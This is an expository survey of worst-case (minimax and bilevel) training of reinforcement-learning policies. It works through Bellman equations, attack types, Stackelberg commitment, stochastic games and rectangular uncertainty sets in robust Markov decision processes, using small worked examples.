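# Minimax and bilevel training of policies against a worst-case adversary

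## Policies, adversaries and the worst-case objective

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the rule by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Ordinary training assumes the policy will later face the same conditions it met in training. Minimax and bilevel training instead add an adversary, who may interfere within stated limits, and look for the policy that earns the most reward under the most damaging interference those limits allow. The party choosing the policy is called the defender, agent, victim or protagonist. The adversary may be a real attacker, or it may represent ignorance of the real conditions, as when a robot's joints have more friction than the simulator assumed or a probability was estimated from too little data.

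Planning for the worst disturbance is useful because a policy that withstands typical disturbances may still fail under bad ones. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained policies on three Atari games with a standard algorithm and then altered what the policies observed. Random alterations did little harm, but alterations within the same size limit that were computed to mislead the policies almost disabled them.

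### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

The usual model of a policy's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

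Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a three-state example small enough to solve by hand. We call the states Start, Good and Bad. At Start, the defender picks action $a_1$ or $a_2$. Action $a_1$ leads to Good with probability $p$ and to Bad with probability $1-p$, and $a_2$ swaps these probabilities. From Good or Bad, the process returns to Start whatever the defender does. Leaving Good gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

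This process never ends, so the plain sum of rewards would be infinite. The discounted return fixes that by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps off counts for about a third of its face value. The value function $v(s)$ of a policy is the return it earns on average when it begins in state $s$. For a policy that reaches Good with probability $q$ on each visit to Start, the values satisfy

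$$v(\text{Start}) = \gamma\,[\,q\,v(\text{Good}) + (1-q)\,v(\text{Bad})\,],$$
$$v(\text{Good}) = 1 + \gamma\,v(\text{Start}), \qquad v(\text{Bad}) = \gamma\,v(\text{Start}).$$

Substituting the second line into the first gives $v(\text{Start}) = \gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$, the value is 3.79 for always playing $a_1$ and 0.95 for always playing $a_2$.

Each of those lines has the same form: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the defender lands, averaged over the possibilities. That is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. For the best policy, the equation takes the maximum over actions:

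$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,v(s')\,].$$

The Bellman optimality equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting point. Such a policy needs no memory or randomness, but this no longer holds once there is an adversary. To find the solution, one can start from any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, which multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$ each time.

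A linear program can also solve an MDP. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to constraints that compare other weighted sums of the same unknowns with fixed numbers. Standard solvers handle even large linear programs efficiently, so it is useful to rewrite a harder-looking problem as one. For an MDP, the linear program replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with one inequality per action, each requiring $v(s)$ to be at least what that action would earn, and finds the smallest values that satisfy all the inequalities.

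### Where the adversary can interfere

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each step of an MDP into four points at which the policy and its environment exchange information, and lets the adversary corrupt any of them. A state attack moves the defender to another state, while an observation attack changes only the observation the policy receives. An action attack replaces the chosen action before it takes effect, and a reward attack changes the reward the defender receives. Work on robust MDPs lets the adversary, often called Nature in that literature, control the transition probabilities themselves.

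These powers overlap. In the three-state example, swapping $a_1$ and $a_2$ has the same effect as changing $p$ from 0.8 to 0.2, and either attack reduces the return of the $a_1$ policy from 3.79 to 0.95. An observation attack works less directly. If the adversary reports Good while the defender is at Start, the policy plays the action it would have played at Good, where both actions lead to the same place and ordinary training had no reason to prefer either. A policy that plays $a_1$ everywhere loses nothing, but one that plays $a_2$ at Good now plays it at Start and ends up in the trap.

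McMahan and colleagues measured the damage an adversary could do in a ten-by-ten grid. The defender has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one, earns 1 for each step spent at the goal, and loses 20 for entering a lava cell. Without an attack, the best policy earns 3. The adversary could act only in two unmonitored patches, toward the other two corners. An optimal attack on the true state reduced the return to 0, an attack on observations to −100, and an attack on actions to −160. The researchers then computed a policy that took the attacks into account. It passes between the patches and still earns 3 under the strongest attack. Robustness did not reduce the return in this grid because a safe route of the same length happened to exist.

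Much of the size of those losses comes from the way perturbations in reinforcement learning compound over a run, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. An image classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next, but a policy's wrong action puts the defender in a state where the next wrong action may lose more reward.

All of these attacks target a finished policy. Tampering during training is a different threat because it can change the policy that is learned. A finished policy that maps observations to actions doesn't use the reward, so falsifying the reward doesn't change its behaviour. During training, however, the algorithm uses the reward to update the policy, so a false reward can change what it learns. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews earlier work in which altered rewards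 led Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state, to adopt the policy the attacker wanted. One such method needs a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, also counts the policy itself among the targets, because an attacker with enough access can edit the network's parameters directly.

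### The outer problem and the inner problem

Write $V(\pi,\nu)$ for the defender's expected return when the defender uses policy $\pi$ and the adversary uses strategy $\nu$. The worst-case objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in N}\ V(\pi,\nu),$$

where $N$ is the set of strategies open to the adversary. The inner problem is the minimisation: hold the policy fixed and find the strategy that hurts it most. The outer problem is the maximisation, in which the defender chooses a policy knowing that the worst strategy for that policy will follow. A best response is the strategy that is optimal for one party when the other's strategy is fixed, so the inner problem computes the adversary's best response to $\pi$. (An adversary with goals of its own also has a best response, but it need not be the most harmful strategy, and the problem is then bilevel.)

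Solving the outer problem guarantees the defender a minimum return. If $\pi^*$ is a solution and its worst-case return over $N$ is $c$, then its return is at least $c$ against every strategy in $N$, including those that nobody has yet invented. The guarantee does not cover strategies outside $N$.

The worst case therefore depends heavily on the perturbation budget, which limits how far the adversary may change things. For attacks on observations, the budget is usually a single number $\epsilon$, the most that any coordinate of the observation may change. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) follows earlier work in using 0.05, 0.075 and 0.15 for three simulated robots. McMahan and colleagues allow limits that depend on the situation, for instance that a doctored image must resemble the true one. When the adversary controls transition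 probabilities, the budget can cap how far each probability may be from an estimate, and the probabilities within these limits form an uncertainty set. Training without a budget is pointless, because an adversary that can send the defender from Start to Bad every time reduces every policy's value to zero.

A weaker adversary in the three-state example picks $p$ once, anywhere between 0 and 1, after seeing the policy. A policy that plays $a_1$ with probability $x$ on each visit to Start reaches Good with probability $xp + (1-x)(1-p)$. The adversary can reduce this to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$ by setting $p$ to 0 or 1, so a policy that always plays the same action earns nothing. The worst-case return is highest at $x = 1/2$, where the return is 2.37 whatever $p$ is. Tossing a coin is therefore the best policy among those that depend only on the current state, though it would lower the return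 in the ordinary MDP. If $p$ were actually 0.8, it would earn 1.42 less than the 3.79 available.

That example took one line of algebra, but in general every policy the defender considers creates a new inner problem, and the full problem may be NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, where "fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists expect that none exists, so designers facing an NP-hard problem look for easier special cases or accept a method that sometimes fails or takes very long. McMahan and colleagues show that defending against observation attacks is NP-hard in general, even for a defender who would settle for a nearly optimal policy.

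### Training against a single known attack

McMahan and colleagues observe that nearly all proposed defences avoid this difficulty by skipping the inner minimisation and training against the best known attack. In the three-state example, suppose that attack is $p = 0$. Training against it yields the policy "always play $a_2$", which has a return of 4.74, the highest possible in this MDP. The adversary then switches to $p = 1$, and the return falls to zero. Retraining yields "always play $a_1$", the adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

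When the attack is fixed at some $\nu_0$, the defender maximises $V(\pi,\nu_0)$, which does not depend on any other attack. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with the attack as part of its environment. Its solution will exploit any regularity in $\nu_0$, and nothing in the training discourages a policy that fails against every other attack. McMahan and colleagues add that an attacker could even advertise a false attack to bait the defender into a policy that suits the attacker.

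Large systems also fail, though less completely than the toy. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level. The adversary is the opposing player and can only make legal moves. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against an undefended KataGo network by getting it to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions, and the defended program never lost to that adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained the same adversary further against the defended program. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using a slight variant of the original attack and 8% of the computing power that the defence had used.

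They also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. A newly trained adversary still won 81% of games against the final program, using less than 5% as much compute. The program was harder to beat when it searched more positions before each move. Training against known attacks stops those attacks from working and may make the next one harder to find, but it cannot guarantee a minimum level of performance against every adversary, as solving the inner problem would.

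The same gap distorts testing. Andam and colleagues ran 432 variants of one learned attack against each of six defences, and the variants that did the most damage to one defence mostly differed from those that did the most damage to another. One of their policies, trained to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, had a return of 5,781 without an attack and 4,701 against the strongest attacker from one family, but only 1,624 against an attacker from a second family. Returns under attack vary widely between episodes, but a tester who used only the first family would have called the policy robust. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per policy, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. Even so, the lowest return they found is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because the strongest attacker may be one that nobody trained.

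## Minimax and bilevel formulations, and when they give the same answer

The minimax formulation uses the worst-case objective $\max_\pi \min_\nu V(\pi,\nu)$, which assumes that the adversary's only goal is to lower the defender's return. It suits an adversary that represents the defender's ignorance, because the defender then wants protection against whatever turns out to be true. A real attacker usually has its own goal, like a burglar who wants the jewellery and causes the owner's loss as a side effect. McMahan and colleagues give the example of an attacker that earns a point each time the victim's action matches a policy chosen by the attacker, regardless of the effect on the victim's return.

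The bilevel formulation therefore gives the adversary its own return, $U(\pi,\nu)$. The adversary's best responses to a policy $\pi$ form the set

$$BR(\pi) = \arg\max_{\nu \in N}\ U(\pi,\nu),$$

and the defender picks the policy with the highest $V(\pi,\nu)$, knowing that $\nu$ will come from $BR(\pi)$. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm moves first and a rival reacts. The defender is the leader and the adversary the follower. The leader must be unable to back out, and the follower must see what the leader has committed to. A deployed policy that an attacker can study at leisure roughly fits that description.

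A small patrol problem shows how the formulations differ. One guard protects two sites, A and B, but can stand at only one. An attack on the guarded site does no harm, while an attack on the unguarded site gives the defender a loss of 2 at A or 4 at B. The defender's policy is the probability $x$ of guarding A.

### Saddle points and the minimax theorem

Suppose the adversary is purely hostile and neither party randomises. If the defender chooses first, the adversary attacks whichever site is unguarded, so the defender does best to guard B and gets −2. If the defender saw which site the adversary had chosen, it would guard that site and get 0. Moving second never hurts when the two parties' objectives are exactly opposed, so $\max_\pi\min_\nu V$ is always at most $\min_\nu\max_\pi V$, and here they differ by 2.

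Randomising removes the difference. If the defender guards A with probability $x$, an attack on A gives the defender $-2(1-x)$ on average, and an attack on B gives $-4x$. Raising $x$ improves the first and worsens the second, so the defender does best where they are equal, at $x = 1/3$, with a return of −4/3. If the adversary chooses first instead and attacks A with probability $y$, the defender gets $-4(1-y)$ by guarding A and $-2y$ by guarding B. These are equal at $y = 2/3$, where the defender again gets −4/3.

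The pair $x = 1/3$, $y = 2/3$ is a saddle point. In general, a saddle point is a pair $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ with

$$V(\pi,\nu^*)\ \le\ V(\pi^*,\nu^*)\ \le\ V(\pi^*,\nu)\qquad\text{for all } \pi \text{ and } \nu,$$

so that neither party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Where a saddle point exists, the order of moves makes no difference to the return.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a whole class of games has one. Let the defender and the adversary each have finitely many actions, and let the matrix $M$ hold the defender's return for each pair. If both parties may randomise, with probability vectors $p$ and $q$, then

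$$\max_p \min_q\ p^{\top} M q\ =\ \min_q \max_p\ p^{\top} M q .$$

The common number is the value of the game. One proof that the two sides reach the same number uses linear programming. The defender maximises $v$ subject to $v \le -2(1-x)$ and $v \le -4x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. The adversary minimises $w$ subject to $w \ge -4(1-y)$ and $w \ge -2y$. These two programs are duals, meaning that each gives bounds on the other's optimal value, and the duality theorem of linear programming shows that their optimal values are equal.

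Maurice Sion extended the theorem to continuous choices in 1958. It holds if both parties choose from convex sets, at least one of which is closed and bounded, and $V$ is continuous, concave in the defender's choice and convex in the adversary's. Without concavity, the order of moves can change the result. Suppose each party picks a number between 0 and 1 and $V$ is the squared distance between the two numbers, which is convex in the defender's number. A defender that goes first gets 0, because the adversary copies its number. A defender that goes second gets at least 1/4. A defender that goes first can also guarantee an average of 1/4 by choosing 0 or 1 with a fair coin toss whose result the adversary doesn't see.

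A neural network policy's return is generally not concave in the network's weights, so the theorem does not guarantee a saddle point between one defending network and one attacking network. Randomising over a finite collection of networks on each side restores the guarantee, because each network is then a row or column of a matrix. Solving $\max_\pi\min_\nu V$ guarantees the defender a minimum return whether or not a saddle point exists. If one does exist, the defender also loses nothing by revealing its policy first.

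The adversary in these calculations sees the probability $x$ but not where the guard is standing. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes committing to a mixture from randomising over which action to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees the drawn action before moving. A hostile adversary that could see the guard would reduce the return of the $x = 1/3$ policy to −8/3, which is worse than always guarding B. An attacker that intercepts an action after the policy has drawn it has the same advantage, so randomising does not help the defender against it.

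### An adversary with its own goal

Now suppose the adversary gains 3 from attacking A when it is unguarded and 1 from attacking B when it is unguarded, while the defender's losses stay at 2 and 4. Attacking A earns the adversary $3(1-x)$ on average and attacking B earns $x$, so it attacks A whenever $x$ is below 3/4. In that range the defender's return is $-2(1-x)$, which rises toward −0.5 as $x$ approaches 3/4. Above 3/4 the adversary switches to B, and the defender's return is less than −3.

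At exactly $x = 3/4$ both attacks earn the adversary 3/4, and the defender's return is −0.5 or −3 depending on which one it picks. Game theorists have two conventions for such ties. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks them in the leader's favour, and a weak one breaks them against the leader:

$$\text{strong:}\quad \max_\pi \max_{\nu\in BR(\pi)} V(\pi,\nu), \qquad\qquad \text{weak:}\quad \sup_\pi \min_{\nu\in BR(\pi)} V(\pi,\nu).$$

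The strong value of the patrol game is −0.5, attained at $x = 3/4$. The weak value is also −0.5, but no policy attains it, which is why the weak definition uses a supremum where the strong one uses a maximum. The defender gets −0.52 by playing $x = 0.74$ and −0.502 by playing $x = 0.749$, but at $x = 0.75$ the pessimistic return drops to −3.

The defender's ability to commit makes these returns possible. If both parties chose simultaneously, the only equilibrium would have the guard at A with probability 3/4 and the adversary attacking A with probability 2/3, giving the defender a return of −4/3. The defender's probabilities are the same as in the strong solution, so the whole difference of 0.83 in return comes from how the adversary chooses when it is indifferent.

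The drop in the leader's payoff in the patrol example is the normal case, as Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable*. They fix the follower's payoffs, draw the leader's payoffs from any continuous distribution, and show that with probability one the best commitment under favourable tie-breaking is unique and is either a single action or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The drop is rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are uniform between $-W$ and $W$, the chance of a mixed optimum with a drop of at most $\Delta$ shrinks in proportion to $\Delta/W$ as $W$ grows.

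The leader can usually avoid the tie by changing its strategy slightly, with little loss of return. An earlier theorem by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, which Bulinski and colleagues build on, shows that the strong and weak values are equal in almost every finite game, so a leader can get as close as it likes to the strong value even when the follower breaks ties against it. The exceptions are games with extra constraints that rule out this small change. For example, if the guard works a four-night rota, $x$ must be a multiple of 1/4, and the best pessimistic choice is $x = 1/2$, with a return of −1.

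How far the defender should step back depends on how precisely the adversary optimises. Suppose the adversary may choose any attack whose gain is within $\delta$ of the best, and the defender assumes the worst of those. The defender must keep $x$ below $(3-\delta)/4$ to rule out an attack on B, and its return is then just under $-(1+\delta)/2$. A margin of $\delta = 0.2$ lowers the return from −0.5 to −0.6. At $\delta = 5/3$, $x$ falls to $1/3$ and the return to −4/3, which is the minimax solution, so the defender plans as if the adversary were hostile.

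### One linear program per response

The defender in the patrol game could find its best commitment by inspection. A larger game needs an algorithm, and trying out mixtures on a grid is hopeless: with ten sites and probabilities in steps of one per cent, there are about 4.3 trillion of them. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published an exact method in 2006, in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*. It asks, for each action $b$ of the adversary, what the defender could earn at best if its policy made $b$ a best response. With $p_a$ for the probability of the defender's action $a$, the question is a linear program:

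$$\max_p \sum_a p_a V(a,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p_a U(a,b) \ge \sum_a p_a U(a,b')\ \text{ for every } b',\quad \sum_a p_a = 1,\quad p_a \ge 0 .$$

Some of these programs have no solution because no policy would induce the corresponding response. The best solution among the rest is the strong Stackelberg commitment.

The patrol game requires two programs, one for each target. To provoke an attack on A, the defender maximises $-2(1-x)$ subject to $3(1-x) \ge x$, which gives $x = 3/4$ and a payoff of −0.5. To provoke an attack on B, it maximises $-4x$ subject to $x \ge 3(1-x)$, which also gives $x = 3/4$, but with a payoff of −3. The defender chooses the first program's solution because its payoff is higher. Because the constraints allow equality, this solution is at the tie, and its value of −0.5 is the optimistic one. Anyone who plans to use the answer should tighten the constraint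 by a margin such as the $\delta$ above.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table because there is one program for each of the adversary's actions. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk merge these programs into one. Its solution also describes the best policy for a leader that can send the follower a signal before the follower moves, though these signals don't help the leader in a one-step game with two parties.

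No polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a game whose parties have different goals. In a Nash equilibrium, both parties choose at once and neither would gain by switching alone. If one party commits first, the search for a mutually consistent pair of choices becomes an ordinary optimisation problem.

### Exact opponents

If the adversary's gain is the defender's loss, then $U = -V$, and maximising $U$ is the same as minimising $V$. Every strategy in $BR(\pi)$ therefore gives the defender the same return, $\min_\nu V(\pi,\nu)$, so ties no longer matter and the strong and weak definitions both reduce to the minimax objective. This argument requires the inner problem to have a solution, but it doesn't require randomisation or von Neumann's minimax theorem, so it holds for neural networks as well as patrols. The theorem is needed only to show that the defender would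 do no better by moving simultaneously or second.

In the patrol game, exact opposition means that the adversary gains 2 at an unguarded A and 4 at an unguarded B. The program for an attack on A then has the constraint $2(1-x) \ge 4x$, and the program for an attack on B has the reverse inequality. Both programs give $x = 1/3$ and a payoff of −4/3 for the patroller, so how the adversary breaks the tie between A and B no longer affects the result.

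The adversary's return doesn't have to be exactly opposed to the defender's. Any return of the form $U = c(\pi) - kV$ with $k$ positive leads to the minimax problem, because rescaling the adversary's gains or adding a sum that depends only on the defender's policy doesn't change the adversary's choices. Changing what the adversary prefers can change the answer. For example, an adversary that gains 1 at either unguarded site attacks A as long as $x$ is below 1/2, and the defender can approach a return of −1.

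Because $BR(\pi)$ is a subset of $N$, the minimum over $BR(\pi)$ can be higher than the minimum over $N$ but never lower. A defender that knows the adversary's goal can therefore always do at least as well as the minimax value.

### Whether to rely on the adversary's goal

The obvious objection to the bilevel formulation is that the defender rarely knows $U$. The patrol game puts a price on a mistake in either direction:

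| Defender's policy | Adversary gains 3 at A, 1 at B | Purely hostile adversary |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 1/3$ (minimax) | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| $x = 0.74$ (bilevel) | −0.52 | −2.96 |

Assuming pure hostility when the adversary actually prefers A lowers the defender's return by 0.81, and the opposite mistake lowers it by 1.63. A defender that gives probability $\theta$ to an adversary that prefers A and $1-\theta$ to a hostile one expects a return of $-2\theta + (6\theta - 4)x$ for any $x$ from 1/3 up to 3/4. This rises with $x$ only when $\theta$ is above 2/3. So the defender should play the minimax policy unless it is more than two-thirds sure that the adversary prefers A, and no policy in between is better than both extremes. The two-thirds threshold depends on the numbers in this example.

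An attacker can misrepresent its goal as well as its planned attack. A hostile adversary that convinced the defender it cared mainly about A would gain 2.96 per attack instead of 1.33. It would gain nothing from this deception if the defender used the minimax policy.

Sometimes there is good independent evidence about the attacker's goals. Bulinski and colleagues list systems built on Stackelberg models that scheduled security at Los Angeles airport, assigned air marshals to flights and planned Coast Guard patrols. In such settings, it would be odd to treat every site's loss as the attacker's gain if, say, one target is expensive to repair but of no interest to anybody. The usual compromise is to allow for several types of attacker, each with a probability. With $k$ types and $n$ possible attacks, the direct extension of the method above requires solving $n^k$ programs, one for each combination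 of responses. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard when the number of types can grow.

For most policies in reinforcement learning, there is no comparable evidence about the adversary's interests, and often no attacker with a goal at all. The sensible default is then to assume a purely hostile adversary. The bilevel form is worth its extra risk when the adversary's interests are well documented and hard to fake.

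### Games with many steps

The discussion so far covers a single decision, but a policy makes thousands. When the two parties' interests are exactly opposed, the one-step theory carries over almost unchanged. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that every discounted stochastic game (an MDP in which two opposed parties both act) with finite states and actions has a value, and that each party has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) starts from this result.

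Shapley's proof contains an algorithm that starts with a guess at the value of every state. For each state, it builds a table with a row for each of the defender's actions and a column for each of the adversary's. Each entry is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the guessed value of the next state. The algorithm solves the table as a one-step game, by linear programming if necessary, and uses the game's value as the new guess. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in an ordinary MDP. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves the same convergence for games in which one party leads and the other follows at every state. These results assume that the defender sees the true state, so they do not help against falsified observations.

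The method fails when the adversary has its own goal. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) traces this to the step that replaces a payoff table with its value, because with two separate payoffs a table can have several equilibria worth different amounts, so there is no unique number to pass back. Letting one party commit settles which outcome to aim for, but creates another problem, because a threat made at one state changes what the adversary does at earlier ones.

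Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012) use this difficulty to prove NP-hardness in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*. In their game, the adversary first decides whether to stay out, at a loss of $W$, or to enter. If it enters, chance picks one of $n$ items. If the adversary concedes the item, the defender gains $n$ times the item's value and the adversary loses $n$ times its weight. If it refuses, the defender can punish it by the same amount or let it go. When the defender has threatened punishment, the adversary loses the same amount either way, so it concedes if ties are broken in the defender's favour. The defender would like to threaten at every item, but the adversary's expected loss from entering equals the total weight of the items under threat. Once that exceeds $W$, the adversary stays out and the defender gets nothing. Choosing the best set of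 threats is therefore the knapsack problem, packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, which is NP-hard.

The knapsack argument applies even to a defender with unlimited memory. Letchford and colleagues prove hardness separately for policies that depend only on the current state and for policies that remember a fixed number of steps. Their construction also shows how memory can help the defender. Suppose play can reach the same state by two routes. The adversary will cooperate on the first route only if the defender has promised a certain action at that state, and on the second only if the defender has promised the opposite action. A policy that remembers the route can keep both promises, while a policy without memory can keep only one.

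This contradicts *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012), which states that policies depending only on the current state are sufficient and gives integer programs for finding them. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view, and the two-route case supports it. These integer programs are still useful for finding a good memoryless policy, but using such a policy may reduce the defender's return.

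Dibangoye and colleagues also prove that working backwards from the last step can fail. Replacing the policy's choice at one stage with the choice that looks best there may produce a policy that is no longer an equilibrium, even when the long-run values are correct. Their example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot. A leader who reasons step by step stops at once, so the leader receives 1 and the follower 0, although they could have received 2 and 4 respectively.

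Their remedy is to work out the adversary's best response only once the policy is complete. Until then, the algorithm keeps, for each partly built policy, the set of all situations that some response by the adversary could have produced, together with what each party has earned so far. It treats these sets as the states of a new, deterministic MDP, and this conversion does not reduce the value that can be achieved. The sets grow fast, so the algorithm discards members that another member beats for both parties and approximates the rest, with a provable bound on the error. On security and resource-allocation benchmarks, it found better policies than integer programming did, and in less time. Still, finding even the best memoryless policy without randomisation is NP-hard.

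Letchford and colleagues can also approximate the best commitment in polynomial time if the defender has full memory and can send the adversary a recommendation at each state. The timing of these recommendations matters, because in games played out as a tree of moves, the problem stays NP-hard if a mediator hands each party its whole plan at the start (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2023). *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) gives an algorithm for recommendations that arrive during play, and its running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the required precision. However, few attackers of a trained policy will listen for its recommendations. A defender who cannot count on this has to choose between a hard bilevel problem and the minimax problem, which is far easier but more pessimistic.

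## What the adversary may choose, and when its problem becomes intractable

The minimax problem stays easy to solve over many steps if the adversary can choose separately at every state, as it does in Shapley's stochastic games. An adversary that represents uncertainty about the environment often can't do this, because one unknown number, such as the friction in a robot's joints, may affect many states. The adversary's choice at one of those states then determines its choice at the others.

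A robust MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities $P$ the defender does not know exactly. The defender knows only that $P$ belongs to an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ (some papers say ambiguity set) and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ V(\pi,P).$$

The adversary knows the policy when it picks $P$ and cannot change $P$ during play, while the policy can react to everything that has happened so far. Designers usually build $\mathcal P$ around an estimate from data. Grand-Clément points out that if this set contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the optimal policy's return is at least its computed worst case with at least 95% confidence.

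Without further conditions on $\mathcal P$, most of the convenient properties of ordinary MDPs can fail.

### Two models and a policy with memory

If $\mathcal P$ contains only two models of the three-state example, $p=0$ and $p=1$, the best memoryless policy is still the coin toss, because an adversary that could choose any $p$ needed only these two extremes. Its return is $\tfrac12\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$.

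A policy with memory can toss a coin on the first visit to Start and watch what happens. If $a_1$ led to Good or $a_2$ led to Bad, the adversary picked $p=1$, and otherwise it picked $p=0$. From the second visit on, the policy knows which action leads to Good and always plays it. The first visit contributes $\gamma/2 = 0.45$ on average. The second comes two steps later and begins a run worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)=4.74$, which discounting reduces to $0.81 \times 4.74 = 3.84$. The total is

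$$\gamma\left(\tfrac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)\approx 4.29 .$$

This problem has no saddle point, because a defender who learned $p$ before choosing a policy would earn 4.74.

The policy with memory earns more only because the adversary must choose either $p=0$ or $p=1$ and keep it. If the adversary may also choose $p=1/2$, both actions reach Good half the time, the policy learns nothing from the first outcome, and every policy earns 2.37. Memory also gives no advantage if the adversary may switch between $p=0$ and $p=1$ from one visit to the next, because it can then always pick the model that is worse for the policy's next move.

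### A fixed policy that is NP-hard to evaluate

The inner problem can be hard even when the defender has nothing to decide. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof from Joel Goh and colleagues. The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether, among $n$ towns joined by one-way roads, some round trip visits every town exactly once.

The proof turns the map into a robust MDP. Each town is a state, and the defender has only one action and earns a reward of 1 for each visit to a home town and 0 elsewhere. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of a town must add up to 1, as in any MDP, and so must the probabilities on the roads into it. These constraints are linear, so the uncertainty set is convex.

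The adversary tries to keep the process away from home for as long as possible, but the constraint on incoming roads forces the process to spend equal shares of time, in the long run, in all the towns it can reach from home. The average time between visits home is therefore at most $n$ steps. For a given average, trips of unequal length raise the discounted return, because an early visit adds more than a late one takes away. So the return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary attains this minimum only if every trip home takes exactly $n$ steps.

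The adversary can make every trip take $n$ steps exactly when the map has a Hamiltonian cycle. If it has one, the adversary sends the process around it. Conversely, Garrett Birkhoff's theorem shows that any probabilities satisfying both constraints are a mixture of fixed routes, each with one road into and one road out of every town. If every trip takes $n$ steps, each of these routes must pass through all $n$ towns before returning home. With ten towns and $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case return is 1.54 if a Hamiltonian cycle exists and higher if it doesn't. A fast way to compute worst-case returns would therefore be a fast way to find out whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

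The adversary's problem is hard because of the constraint on incoming roads. If the adversary makes the road from town A to town C more likely, it has to make the other roads into C less likely, so it cannot plan for one town at a time.

### Rectangular sets

Rectangularity rules out such links. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

$$\mathcal P = \prod_{s} \mathcal P_s .$$

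The adversary then picks the transition probabilities for all the actions at state $s$ from $\mathcal P_s$, independently of its choices at other states. The set $\mathcal P$ is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary also picks separately for each action, so that $\mathcal P = \prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{sa}$. The name comes from rectangles, in which any allowed horizontal coordinate can be paired with any allowed vertical one.

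The three-state example with $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1 is s-rectangular, because only the transitions out of Start are uncertain. It is not (s,a)-rectangular, because a single $p$ fixes the results of both actions. If the adversary could set them separately, it would make both actions lead to Bad, and every policy would earn 0 instead of at most 2.37.

The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets differ partly in when the adversary moves. An (s,a)-rectangular set describes an adversary that sees the defender's action before responding, because preparing a separate response to each action has the same effect. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary must commit before it sees the action. Grand-Clément therefore matches (s,a)-rectangular problems with perfect-information stochastic games, in which the parties take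 turns and see each other's moves, and s-rectangular problems with concurrent games, in which both move at once. A general set is closer to a game in which the adversary makes one secret move at the start, which the defender can try to infer from what it observes.

| Uncertainty set (closed) | What the adversary can coordinate | Saddle point | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Everything, in one choice of model | May not exist | May need memory and randomness |
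| s-rectangular and convex | The actions at one state | Exists | Memoryless, may need randomness |
| (s,a)-rectangular | Nothing beyond one action at one state | Exists | Memoryless and deterministic |

The two-model problem shows why the convexity condition for s-rectangular sets matters. The problem is also s-rectangular, and the only reason it has no saddle point is that its set contains $p=0$ and $p=1$ but nothing between them.

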